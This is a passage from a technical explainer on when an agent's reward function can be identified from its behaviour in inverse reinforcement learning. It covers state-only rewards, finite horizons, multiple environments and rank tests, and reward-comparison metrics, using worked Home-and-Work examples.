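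Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain a policy exactly when some value function satisfies all these equations at once, and often none does. In the Home and Work example, the agent at Home prefers staying by 1.39, so Home must be worth $1.39/0.9 = 1.54$ more than Work. But at Work the agent is indifferent between staying and going Home, so the two places must be worth the same. No reward that depends only on the place can produce this behaviour, so the state-only assumption, unlike an anchor, can conflict with the observed choices.

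When the conflict is small, the analyst may still want the nearest state-only reward. Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the value function that best fits the equations by least squares. In this example, that function makes Home worth 0.77 more than Work, halfway between the two requirements. The resulting rewards still depend on the action: in both places, the reward for staying is 0.69 higher than the reward for moving.

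An agent that heads for Home 80% of the time from either state does fit the assumption. Home is again worth 1.54 more than Work, and this time the agent's choices in both states imply that difference. The general formula then gives $R(\text{Home}) - R(\text{Work}) = 1.54$.

Even a perfect fit does not confirm that the reward depends only on the state. Suppose the agent is indifferent between the two places but dislikes leaving Home and staying at Work, each of which lowers its reward by 1.39. It will also head for Home 80% of the time from either state. An analyst who assumes a state-only reward will wrongly conclude that the agent likes being at Home. Rawat and Rust consider the assumption rarely suitable in economics, where payoffs usually depend on what people do. For instance, a traveller pays a fare for the trip, not for being at the destination.

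### When a state-only reward is unique

Suppose that two value functions both satisfy the equations above, and let $\kappa$ be the difference between them. Subtracting one set of equations from the other gives

$$\sum_{s'} \big(P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,b)\big)\,\kappa(s') = 0$$

for every state and every pair of actions. In other words, nothing the agent does affects the expected value of $\kappa$ at the next step. A constant $\kappa$ always has this property and only adds a constant to the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when no other $\kappa$ has it. They state this as a condition on kernels, since the kernel of a matrix is the set of vectors that it turns into zero.

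In a deterministic environment, one can check the condition from a map of the possible moves. Two states are linked if the agent can choose between them from some third state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Each choice between two states reveals the difference in their values, so a chain of choices reveals the difference in value between the states at its ends. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. If the agent can start from a state but never enter it, the condition fails, because no choice depends on that state's value and its reward could be anything.

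The condition fails in any system that alternates between two groups of states. Suppose someone spends each day at the office or in the park and each night at home or in a bar. By day, they choose only between home and the bar, and by night only between the office and the park. Adding $c$ to the reward of both daytime states and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from the reward of both night-time states would not change their behavior, because each day's gain cancels against the following night's discounted loss, $c - \gamma \cdot c/\gamma = 0$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, every day could be better by 9 and every night worse by 10. An endless record of their choices would reveal how much they prefer the park to the office, but not whether they prefer days to nights. It would reveal both if they could sometimes stay at the office overnight, because they would no longer always alternate between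 the two groups.

The test is more complicated when transitions are random, because two states may both be possible next states without the agent having any influence over which one occurs. Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine published a version of the linked-states condition in 2018, but Cao and colleagues point out that it did not make the role of the agent's actions precise, and that on some readings it is not sufficient. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an extreme example in which every action leads to a state drawn uniformly at random. An agent that receives a reward 10 higher in one state cannot reach that state more often, so it chooses its actions at random, just as it would if all states were equally good.

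Cao and colleagues therefore add a requirement for environments with chance. Each state must have as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. If an action can lead to either of two states, for instance, the agent needs a second action with different odds of reaching them. The test by linked states then works as it does in a deterministic environment. If the requirement fails, the analyst has to check the kernel condition directly.

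### What adversarial training adds

Fu, Luo and Levine stated their condition to justify a method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. A classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from those of a learning agent, while the learning agent tries to become indistinguishable. The classifier bases its decision partly on a score of the form

$$g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s),$$

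where $g$ now stands for the candidate reward and $h$ for a potential. The hope is that $h$ will absorb all the shaping and leave the true reward in $g$. In 2018, a reward recovered in this way allowed a simulated four-legged robot to learn a new crawling gait after two of its legs had been disabled, while a policy learned by imitation failed completely.

Kang shows that training alone does not identify the reward. In a deterministic environment with $\lambda = 1$, a perfectly trained classifier's score equals $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which the analyst could have obtained by counting how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. The score splits uniquely into a reward and a potential, up to a constant, only if the reward depends on the state alone and all the states are linked. If $g$ may depend on the action, every shaped version of the reward fits equally well.

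In an environment with chance, the score depends on which next state occurs, but $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ does not, so the classifier may be unable to match it at all. A 2024 method by Zhan, Wu and colleagues replaces $h(s')$ with its average over next states, computed from a learned model of the environment. Kang notes that this fixes the mismatch but still requires the kernel condition. That condition is a property of the environment, so no training procedure can make it hold.

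### A fixed reward over a limited number of steps

An agent that faces a deadline changes its behaviour as the deadline approaches, and these changes provide information about the reward that a stationary policy does not. The last choice depends only on immediate rewards and any final reward for where the agent ends up. Earlier choices also depend on later rewards. If the reward function is the same throughout, the analyst can compare the last choice with earlier ones to separate the effect of immediate rewards from that of future rewards.

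Suppose the Home and Work agent makes only two decisions, with no final reward. At the last decision, it stays at Home 80% of the time and at Work 50% of the time. One step earlier, it stays at Home 90% of the time. The last decision shows that the immediate reward at Home is $\log 4 = 1.39$ higher for staying than for leaving. At the earlier decision, the total advantage of staying is $\log 9 = 2.20$, so the remaining 0.81 must come from future rewards. Dividing by the discount factor of 0.9, Home must be worth $0.81/0.9 = 0.90$ more than Work when one decision remains. This difference could not be recovered from a stationary policy. Up to a constant, the rewards are 0.68 for staying at Home, −0.71 for leaving, and −0.69 for either action at Work.

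The analyst can also check this assumption. If the reward is the same at both steps, the agent must stay at Work 31% of the time at the first decision. Any other frequency would mean that the reward changed between the steps, perhaps because the agent was getting tired. If the reward may change at every step, the deadline removes none of the ambiguity.

For longer problems, Kim and colleagues ask first what the observed choices show about the returns of whole trajectories, and then whether those returns determine the reward of each step. In a deterministic environment without discounting, an entropy-regularised agent that always starts in the same state follows each trajectory with probability proportional to $\exp(G/\lambda)$, where $G$ is the trajectory's return. The frequencies of two trajectories therefore determine the difference between their returns. Working out the reward of each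 step from these totals is like working out the price of each item in a shop from the totals on customers' receipts, and it is possible only if the trajectories contain sufficiently different combinations of steps.

### Three states and two cycles

Cao and colleagues illustrate the second part with three states. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B it must go to A, and from C it must go to B. The agent starts at A, there is no discounting, and the analyst knows the final reward for each state. The last decision reveals the differences between rewards within a state, which leaves one unknown number per state, its value $v$ at the last decision. Every possible run then gives an equation in which $v(A)$ appears as many times as the run visits A, and likewise for B and C. Here are three runs with seven decisions:

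| States at the seven decisions | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B A B A B A | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| A B A C B A B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A C B A C B A | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The first two runs differ by one visit to A in place of one visit to C, so comparing them gives $v(A) - v(C)$. Comparing the second and third gives $v(B) - v(C)$ in the same way. These differences determine the reward up to a constant, which remains unknown because every run has the same number of steps.

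With four decisions, the possible runs are A B A B, A B A C and A C B A. Each visits A twice, so raising the reward for both actions at A by the same amount would raise every return equally and leave the choices unchanged. Five decisions are enough to avoid this, because A B A B A visits A three times and A C B A C visits it twice.

Cao and colleagues' general theorems explain why four decisions were not enough in the example. By Theorem 3, the reward can be identified only if, at some horizon, the agent could be in any of the states at its last decision. Theorem 4 adds a second condition, that the vectors of expected discounted visits, one for each sequence of actions, have as many independent directions as there are states. If both conditions hold and the analyst knows the final rewards, the reward is identified up to a constant, but if only the first holds, it is not. With four decisions,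 only the first holds, because the three runs give just two independent directions for three states.

The lengths of the cycles determine whether a longer horizon can help. The agent in the example can return to A in two steps, through B, or in three, through C and B. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor, combinations of the two cycles can take any number of steps from two upwards, and after enough time the agent could be in any state. If C instead led straight back to A, both cycles would take two steps, and the agent would be at A at every other decision whatever it did. This is the alternating system again, and raising the rewards at A by $c$ while lowering those at B and C by $c/\gamma$ would not affect behaviour over any horizon.

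For deterministic environments in which every step can eventually lead to every other, Kim and colleagues prove that the reward is identified at some horizon exactly when the cycle lengths have no common factor greater than one. If the agent could be taking any action in any state after exactly $T_0$ steps, a horizon of $2T_0$ is long enough. Cao and colleagues give a different bound for deterministic environments. If two cycles through the starting state have lengths $R$ and $R'$ with no common factor greater than one, and every state is within $d$ steps of the start, then $d + RR'$ decisions are enough. In the example, this bound is $1 + 2 \times 3 = 7$, though only five decisions are needed. Their result extends to environments with random transitions that meet the earlier requirement of enough independent actions.

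If the agent can stay put in even one state, that state forms a cycle of length one, so the cycle lengths share no common factor greater than one. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists trying to infer what a mouse values to build a maze in which the mouse can stand still. They also give an algorithm that checks for common factors in time proportional to the number of possible transitions.

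The data must include many runs that reach the deadline, because one long trajectory shows the last decision only once. Behaviour far from the deadline adds little information when the agent discounts the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, a difference in value at a deadline 30 steps away is discounted to about 4% of its size, so the policy is almost stationary that far from the deadline.

### The final reward

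The finite-horizon theorems assume that the analyst knows the final reward $F(s)$ that the agent receives for ending in state $s$. Suppose the analyst wrongly takes $F$ to be zero. Potential shaping with $\Phi = F$ adds $\gamma^T F(s_T) - F(s_0)$ to the return over $T$ steps. The first term is the discounted final reward that the analyst left out, and the second does not depend on what the agent does. The shaped reward is also the same function at every step. It therefore fits the agent's behaviour perfectly at any horizon, and the theorems guarantee that the analyst will find it instead of the true reward.

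For example, suppose an agent in the Home and Work environment cares only about being at Home when the day ends, which is worth 5 to it. An analyst who assumes no final reward will infer −0.5 for each step spent at Home, −5 for leaving, 4.5 for going back and zero for staying at Work. The agent will then wrongly appear to slightly dislike being at Home and strongly like going back there.

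## How does watching the same agent in several environments help?

If an analyst watches an agent in only one environment, they have to rely on assumptions about the reward to settle whatever the agent's choices leave open. Watching it in a second environment can replace some of those assumptions with evidence. In the Home and Work example, the myopic and deposit rewards lead to the same behaviour until half of all attempts to leave Home begin to fail. The agent then stays at Home 80% of the time under the myopic reward and 12% under the deposit reward. An analyst who assumed the wrong reward would therefore mispredict the agent's behaviour after the change, but one who can make the change and watch the result can tell which of the two rewards fits.

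### Optimal agents in chosen environments

Amin and Singh were the first to study an analyst who picks the environments. For optimal agents whose reward depends only on the state, they distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Multiplying such a reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment. They call this ambiguity representational and compare it to the choice between dollars and cents. Any other ambiguity is experimental, meaning that the competing reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment.

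When the agent in the maze always takes a shortest path to square $x$, its behaviour does not reveal whether square $y$ also carries a reward. Amin and Singh learn more by moving the walls. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that $y$ is rewarding. In another, the agent goes to $y$ whenever $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that starts seven steps later is worth $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$ times as much, so the reward at $y$ must be at least about half of that at $x$.

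If the analyst can choose any transition probabilities, they can recover the whole reward function. The procedure starts with a knockout tournament to find the best state. The analyst pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or move to the other state in the pair. The agent settles in the better state of each pair, so each environment halves the number of candidates. A second tournament finds the worst state.

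The analyst then makes the best and worst states inescapable. In every other state, the agent can either stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. In the next environment, the analyst raises $\alpha$ if the agent gambled and lowers it if the agent stayed. This search converges to the gamble that is exactly as good as staying, which is how von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assigns a utility to a history. If the best state has reward 1 and the worst has reward 0, the number of environments needed for $d$ states and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$ grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, because the search runs in all states at once. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about twenty environments are enough.

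Few experimenters have that much control. A psychologist can move the walls of a maze but can't make a mouse jump from one corner to the opposite one. When only some environments are available, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that chooses the one guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of reward functions, whatever the agent does in it. If the best possible strategy can guarantee to eliminate a certain volume with $n$ environments, the greedy rule comes within $\varepsilon$ of that volume using at most $n\ln(V/\varepsilon)$ environments, where $V$ is the initial volume.

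In the simulated mazes of 100 squares, observing the agent in a single maze never brought the largest error below 5. Choosing mazes by the greedy rule reduced it to 0.27 after 25 mazes, which is small enough to distinguish squares with a reward of 1 from empty ones. The better of two random ways of choosing mazes reduced the error to 0.97, a level the greedy rule reached after 16 mazes. The program approximated the greedy rule by comparing ten random mazes in each round.

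### Adding a known reward

Adding different known rewards to an agent's hidden reward can help identify it, just as changing where the agent's actions lead can. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) suppose that a person carries a hidden reward $\theta(s)$ from task to task, that each task adds a known reward $R(s)$, and that the person behaves optimally for the sum. For a driver, $\theta$ might cover courtesy to pedestrians and $R$ parking successfully. Because $R$ is in known units, it also fixes the scale of $\theta$, leaving only an additive constant undetermined.

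One environment is then enough if the analyst can vary the task reward. In each state $s$, the person can stay or move permanently to a reference state where all rewards are zero. The person stays when the hidden reward $\theta(s)$ plus the task reward $R(s)$ is positive, and leaves when the sum is negative. If $\theta(s)$ is 0.3, for example, the person stays when $R(s) = 0$, leaves when $R(s) = -0.5$, and stays when $R(s) = -0.25$, so the analyst learns that $\theta(s)$ is between 0.25 and 0.5. If hidden rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.01. The number of demonstrations needed to determine them to within $\varepsilon$ grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and does not depend on the number of states.

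Outside a laboratory, tasks usually arrive in an order that nobody designed. If the same task keeps repeating, the demonstrations never identify $\theta$, but a learner that only has to act on the person's behalf can copy the first one. Amin and colleagues therefore count the learner's mistakes. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates the right one only after a mistake, meaning a proposal that loses more than $\varepsilon$.

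Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains every hidden reward still possible, and acts as if its centre $c$ were the truth. Let $x$ be the vector of discounted visits to each state under the learner's policy, and $x^*$ the same vector under the person's. The learner's policy is at least as good under $c + R$, and the person's is better under $\theta + R$. Adding the two inequalities cancels the task reward and leaves

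$$(\theta - c)\cdot(x^* - x) > 0.$$

So each mistake lets the learner discard half of the ellipsoid and draw a smaller one around the rest. Because the loss from each mistake exceeds $\varepsilon$, hidden rewards very close to the true one survive every cut. The ellipsoid therefore can't shrink forever, and the mistakes must stop. Amin and colleagues prove that the learner makes at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$ mistakes, even if an adversary chooses the tasks.

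### Two environments and a noisy agent

These procedures take many environments because each choice of an optimal agent yields only an inequality. The choices of an entropy-regularised agent yield equations, and Cao and colleagues show that two environments are then typically enough. Suppose the same reward function leads to policy $\pi$ under transition probabilities $P$ and discount factor $\gamma$, and to policy $\tilde\pi$ under $\tilde P$ and $\tilde\gamma$. Each policy gives an expression for the reward in terms of its own unknown value function, $v$ or $\tilde v$. Because the reward is the same, the two expressions must be equal for every state and action:

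$$\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') = \lambda\log\tilde\pi(a\mid s) + \tilde v(s) - \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde v(s').$$

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, these are $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknowns. Any two solutions differ by a pair of functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ that satisfy the same equations without the logarithms:

$$w(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s').$$

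Constants always satisfy these equations, for example $w = c$ and $\tilde w = c(1-\gamma)/(1-\tilde\gamma)$. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing if only constants satisfy them. They prove in Theorem 2 that, for such a pair, either no common reward function exists or the two policies determine it up to a constant.

A change of discount factor shows how this works for Home and Work. The table gives the behaviour that each reward function produces at a discount factor of 0.9 and at 0.5:

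| Reward function | Discount factor | Stays at Home | Stays at Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 0.9 | 80% | 50% |
| Deposit | 0.9 | 80% | 50% |
| Myopic | 0.5 | 80% | 50% |
| Deposit | 0.5 | 4.5% | 98.8% |

Under the myopic reward, both states are worth zero at any discount factor, so making the agent less patient does not change its behavior. The deposit earns just enough interest to compensate an agent with a discount factor of 0.9. That is too little for an agent with a discount factor of 0.5, which faces an extra penalty of $(0.9 - 0.5)\times 10 = 4$ on every step that ends at Home. It therefore withdraws the deposit and stays away from Home.

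Now suppose the analyst sees the first and last rows and does not know the reward. Let $D$ be the value of Home minus the value of Work at a discount factor of 0.9, and $\tilde D$ the same difference at 0.5. The log odds of staying at Home equal the difference in immediate reward between staying and leaving, plus the discount factor times the difference in value. Subtracting one discount factor's log odds from the other's removes the immediate reward:

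$$1.39 - (-3.05) = 0.9D - 0.5\tilde D.$$

Staying leads back to the same state, so the reward for staying is $\log\pi + (1-\gamma)v$. Comparing Home with Work at each discount factor gives

$$0.47 + 0.1D = -3.09 + 0.5\tilde D.$$

Together these give $0.8D = 8.00$, so $D = 10$, which is the deposit reward up to a constant. If the agent had kept to 80% and 50%, the same calculation would have given $D = 0$ and the myopic reward.

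The example has four equations but only three unknowns once the constant is set aside, so the analyst can also check whether a common reward function exists. If one does, the odds of staying at Home times the odds of staying at Work must be the same at every discount factor in this environment. The product is $4 \times 1 = 4$ at a discount factor of 0.9 and $0.047 \times 85 \approx 4$ at 0.5. Any other product at 0.5 would rule out a common reward function.

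People rarely have two known discount factors, but an experimenter can create a second effective discount factor by ending the session at random. If an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 knows that each step will be the last with probability 4/9, it weighs the next step by $0.9 \times 5/9 = 0.5$, provided it does not care which state the session ends in. The analyst still has to know the original discount factor, and finding it is a separate problem.

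Cao and colleagues also tried the method on a random problem with ten states and five actions. They first gave their program one policy, for a discount factor of 0.95, and ran it from six starting points. Each time, it found a reward that reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but was wrong. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the program recovered the true reward up to a constant, with a small numerical error.

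### Checking the condition

Cao and colleagues did not give a quick way to tell whether two environments are value-distinguishing. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a calculation. Write $P_a$ and $\tilde P_a$ for the matrices of transition probabilities under action $a$, and stack the coefficients of the equations for all $k$ actions. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when

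$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma P_{a_1} & I-\tilde\gamma\tilde P_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma P_{a_k} & I-\tilde\gamma\tilde P_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1.$$

The required rank is one less than the full rank of $2n$ because the agent's choices can't determine the reward's additive constant. For three environments, the analyst builds a larger matrix in the same way and needs a rank of $3n-1$. These rank conditions don't depend on the agent's choices, so an experimenter can check a design before collecting data.

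Rolland and colleagues show that when only the discount factor changes, the condition reduces to the kernel condition under which one environment identifies a reward that depends only on the state. The Home and Work example meets this condition. The example of the person who alternates between daytime and night-time places fails it for every pair of discount factors, because a bonus for every day never affects that person's choices, however patient they are. In one-dimensional linear systems with quadratic rewards, however, Cao and colleagues found that two different discount factors are always enough.

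Even if two environments pass the rank test, the reward estimate can be unreliable in practice when they are nearly identical. Suppose the agent has the myopic reward and the analyst overestimates how often it stays at Home in the second environment, recording 81% instead of 80%. Solving the two equations above then gives an error of 0.1 in $D$ if the second discount factor is 0.5, but 1.8 if it is 0.89. The agent behaves almost identically at 0.9 and 0.89 whatever its reward is, so the analyst must infer the reward from tiny differences between the policies, which sampling noise easily obscures.

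The singular values of the matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions, provide a general way to detect this problem. The smallest is always zero because of the constant. Cao and colleagues recommend checking that the ratio of the largest to the second smallest is not too large. For Home and Work, this ratio is 7.5 with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and 360 with 0.9 and 0.89.

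Errors in the transition probabilities also matter, because a small error can change the rank. Rolland and colleagues prove that the rank test gives the correct result on a matrix built from estimates if the matrix's second-smallest singular value exceeds $\varepsilon\sqrt{2k}\max(\gamma,\tilde\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds the error in each estimated transition matrix. In the example, the permitted error is about 0.18 for the first pair of discount factors and 0.004 for the second. The second pair needs nearly two thousand times as many observed transitions, because estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

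### What the agent cannot influence

Some ambiguity remains however many environments the analyst observes the agent in. Suppose the state in the Home and Work example also records whether it is sunny, and the agent's actions do not affect the weather. An extra reward of 5 on every sunny day raises the return of all policies equally, so it has no effect on behaviour. Watching the agent in a sunnier climate does not help, because the bonus is still the same for every policy. Rolland and colleagues prove that whenever part of the state evolves independently of the agent and of the rest of the state, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant. The analyst may be able to learn whether the agent likes Home better in the rain than in the sun, but not whether it likes rain.

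Economic models contain many such variables, including market prices, customer demand and weather. Rolland and colleagues tested a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates at random. With 400 states, identification from two environments requires a rank of 799, but the actual rank was only 552. They then assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three quantities from the firm's accounts: sales, existing capital and new investment. Two environments then determined the three weights exactly, leaving no free constant, because no combination of the three quantities is constant.

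Rolland and colleagues also simulated a windy grid with 100 squares, where a randomly changing wind pushes the agent. Each environment had a different distribution of winds. The ambiguity in the reward shrank as they added environments up to the fourth, then stopped shrinking. They suspect that the number four reflects how many directions the wind could take. The remaining ambiguity did not affect predictions of behaviour under further wind distributions, although the reward itself stayed unidentified.

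### Choosing environments when demonstrations are costly

The rank condition assumes that the policies are known exactly. When demonstrations are limited, an analyst also has to decide where to collect them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for entropy-regularised experts whose reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. In each of $n$ rounds, the learner picks an environment from a fixed list and observes $m$ trajectories there. The goal is to find a reward function whose optimal policy performs well under the expert's true reward in every environment on the list.

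Villin and colleagues measure the information in an environment by the same kind of curvature matrix that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used in their error bound. The curvature is large in directions where a small change in the reward noticeably changes the expert's behaviour. The learner sums the matrices from successive rounds to track the information already collected. To score a candidate environment, it calculates the ratio of the information the environment offers to the information already collected in each direction, and takes the largest ratio. An environment therefore scores highly if it provides information about a direction on which the earlier ones provided little.

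The difficulty is that the curvature depends on the unknown reward. The method therefore starts with a warm-up that visits all environments in turn, until the estimated reward is good enough to compute reliable scores. After that, the learner always picks the environment with the highest score. If the warm-up takes at most half of the rounds and $m$ is not too large, the worst shortfall in return is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

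$$\frac{d_*\,d_U}{n\,m}.$$

Here $d_U$ is the number of independent directions that the environments can together reveal, and $d_*$ is an effective dimension that also accounts for randomness in the transitions. The shortfall falls as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of rounds. The number of environments affects only the warm-up. If the learner instead keeps visiting all environments in turn, the corresponding bound has the number of environments in place of $d_U$, which is much worse when there are many environments that reveal mostly the same directions.

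For an environment that is not on the list, the bound has a second term that more data cannot reduce. This term reflects reward differences that affect behaviour in the new environment but in none of the listed ones. Choosing carefully among the listed environments speeds up learning within the list, but removing the second term requires a list that includes environments where those differences affect behaviour.

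In simulations with 20 states and lists of ten environments, selecting environments made no difference when they all gave the same information about the reward. It helped most when some resembled each other and others were unlike the rest. After 100 demonstrations from such a list, Villin and colleagues tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. The worst shortfall was 0.126 for a variant of the full method that skipped the warm-up, 0.136 for the full method, 0.196 for visiting environments in turn and 0.244 for staying in one.

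The largest saving came in a set of 100 mazes with three goals of unknown value. The variant without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that visiting mazes in turn reached with 100. The claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations is based on this result, but the proof requires a warm-up. The version with a warm-up caught up only after about 60 demonstrations, and the proof's guarantee may not apply to it either. The required warm-up length depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues used a third of the rounds, far fewer than their worst-case bound. They suspect that even this was longer than necessary.

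The learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. These mazes can be as informative as ones with a reachable goal, because an expert who wanders evenly around one reveals that all the squares within reach have the same reward.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, by Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), considers a teacher who already knows the reward and selects environments and feedback to convey it to a learner. Rewards are again weighted sums of features, but the teacher's feedback is free of noise. Larian and colleagues prove that if trajectories in a second environment can differ in ways that trajectories in the first cannot, then feedback in the second can rule out some wrong reward function that even unlimited feedback in the first cannot. For example, routes through a single-storey building do not differ in how many stairs they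 involve, so feedback there cannot teach a robot how much to avoid stairs.

One teaching algorithm lists every inequality that feedback in the available environments could impose on the reward. It repeatedly adds the environment that covers the most inequalities not yet covered, then selects individual pieces of feedback in the same way. In small grid worlds with different layouts, it taught with demonstrations from 4.3 environments on average, and the learner then behaved optimally in layouts it had never seen. With the same number of queries, randomly chosen feedback came from 5.2 environments and left the learner making serious mistakes. The experiment indicates that a handful of environments can contain nearly all the available evidence about a reward. It does not show that an observer who doesn't know the reward could find those environments, because the algorithm uses the true reward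 to work out the feedback.

### A reward that stays the same

All of these methods assume that the agent has the same reward in every environment, apart from any added part that the analyst knows. Without that assumption, the agent's choices in one environment don't help identify its reward in another. The assumption is easier to violate than it sounds, because the theorems require the expected reward of each action to stay the same. If the reward depends on where an action leads, as in the raffle, its expected value changes with the transition probabilities.

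Suppose the agent has the myopic reward, except that each failed attempt to leave Home reduces its reward by 2. This penalty has no effect while every move succeeds. When half of all attempts fail, the expected reward for leaving drops by 1, and the agent stays at Home 91% of the time and at Work 55% of the time. An analyst who assumes that $r(s,a)$ is the same in both environments can solve all four equations exactly. The solution makes Home worth 2.2 less than Work, although the two were equally good before the door began to stick. It also gives rewards of 1.3 for going Home and −3.8 for leaving, up to a constant, instead of −0.7 and −1.6.

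Changing the discount factor while the door still works would expose the mistake. The agent would still stay at Home 80% of the time, so the analyst would infer that the two states have equal value. Trying other failure rates would not help, because the expected penalty and the effect that the analyst attributes to the difference in value both grow in proportion to the failure rate, so every rate leads to the same wrong answer.

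## When does the remaining ambiguity not matter?

Analysts usually want a reward function so they can compute something else, such as the best policy or people's response to a new tax. If every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer, the analyst can use any of them. Skalse and Abate say that such a use tolerates the ambiguity. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) proposes the same test for econometric models in general. A model can determine a quantity only if it has the same value for all equivalent settings of the unknowns. Otherwise the answer depends on the analyst's normalisation.

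### Three standards for comparing rewards

For a given environment and discount factor, the most lenient standard is that the recovered reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. This is enough for someone who will only follow an optimal policy. A stricter standard is that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order by expected return, which matters when an analyst has to choose between imperfect policies. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards give the same ranking exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, successor redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

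The third standard is a distance, for rewards that agree only approximately. Skalse and Abate standardise both rewards before comparing them, and call the resulting measures STARC metrics, for "standardised reward comparison". They standardise first because subtracting one reward function from the other does not give a useful distance. Multiplying a reward by a thousand changes it enormously without affecting the policy order, and a tiny reward is almost equal to its negative even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

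The first step removes shaping and redistribution. Choose any policy $\pi$, use the same one for both rewards, and replace each reward by

$$c(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s') - V^\pi(s),$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward if the reward depends on the next state. This is the gain from taking action $a$ once before following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. The second step divides the result by its overall size, for example the square root of the sum of squares, so that the unit of reward no longer matters. The third step takes half the straight-line distance between the two standardised rewards, which gives a number from 0 to 1.

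For Home and Work, let $\pi$ be the policy of always staying. The standardised reward for staying is then zero in both places, and only the two moves remain:

| Reward function | Leave Home | Go Home | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, deposit | −5.62 | 4.23 | −0.80, 0.60 |
| Invented | −10 | 9 | −0.74, 0.67 |
| Imitator, commuter | −10 | 10 | −0.71, 0.71 |

The first step is the same calculation as the earlier anchor, which set the payoff of staying to zero, so it gives the same −5.62 and 4.23. The distance is 0 between the myopic and deposit rewards, and also between the imitator's and the commuter's. The invented reward is 0.03 from the imitator's and 0.04 from the myopic one.

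A distance of 0 means that two rewards rank policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in exactly opposite orders. In between, the distance limits how much an analyst can lose by using the wrong reward. Suppose the analyst switches from one policy to another that the recovered reward ranks at least as high. The loss under the true reward, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. For some such switch, the loss is also at least another constant times the distance. Skalse and Abate prove that any two distance measures with both bounds agree up to constant factors.

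### Using the reward in the same environment

The behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised agent identifies its reward up to shaping and redistribution, neither of which affects the policy order. Skalse and Abate conclude that every reward that fits such behaviour is at distance 0 from the true one. The myopic and deposit rewards imply opposite reasons for staying at Home, but an analyst comparing policies in the original environment will reach the same conclusions with either one. This guarantee assumes the analyst has the right choice model.

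The behaviour of an optimal agent reveals less. If the agent takes all its optimal actions, an analyst can work out which policies are optimal. Skalse and Abate prove that this is not enough to determine how the reward ranks all policies, except when there is only one state with two actions. For example, the invented reward and the imitator's both make it optimal to go Home and stay there. Starting from Home, an agent with the invented reward gets 0 whether it goes back and forth forever or settles at Work, while the imitator gets 4.7 from going back and forth and 0 from settling at Work. Someone who had to choose between these two policies because they could no longer stay at Home would need to know which reward was right.

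This example also shows that the constants can be large. If an analyst used the invented reward to advise the imitator, settling at Work would look as good as going back and forth. By settling there, the imitator would lose 47% of the gap between its best and worst policies from Home, although the distance between the two rewards is only 0.03. Other rewards that make going Home optimal can be up to 0.41 apart.

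### Using the reward in a different environment

The guarantee for noisy agents disappears if the environment or the discount factor changes. Skalse and Abate's Theorem 52 shows that after any change in the transition probabilities, behaviour in the old environment no longer determines which policies are optimal in the new one. Theorem 54 gives the same result for any change in the discount factor, if there is at least one state where the agent's action affects where it goes next.

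Theorems 53 and 55 show that, whatever behaviour the analyst has observed, the rewards that fit it perfectly include pairs whose distance in the new setting is as close to 1 as one likes. If one of these is the true reward, the analyst may choose the other. The theorems cover all three choice models and hold however small the change is, so a reward learned in an almost identical environment can still be far from the true one.

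The Home and Work record shows how this can happen. A deposit of any size has no effect on behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose it is 100 instead of 10, and the discount factor falls to 0.89. The interest is now slightly too low, and the agent loses $(0.9 - 0.89) \times 100 = 1$ on every step that ends at Home:

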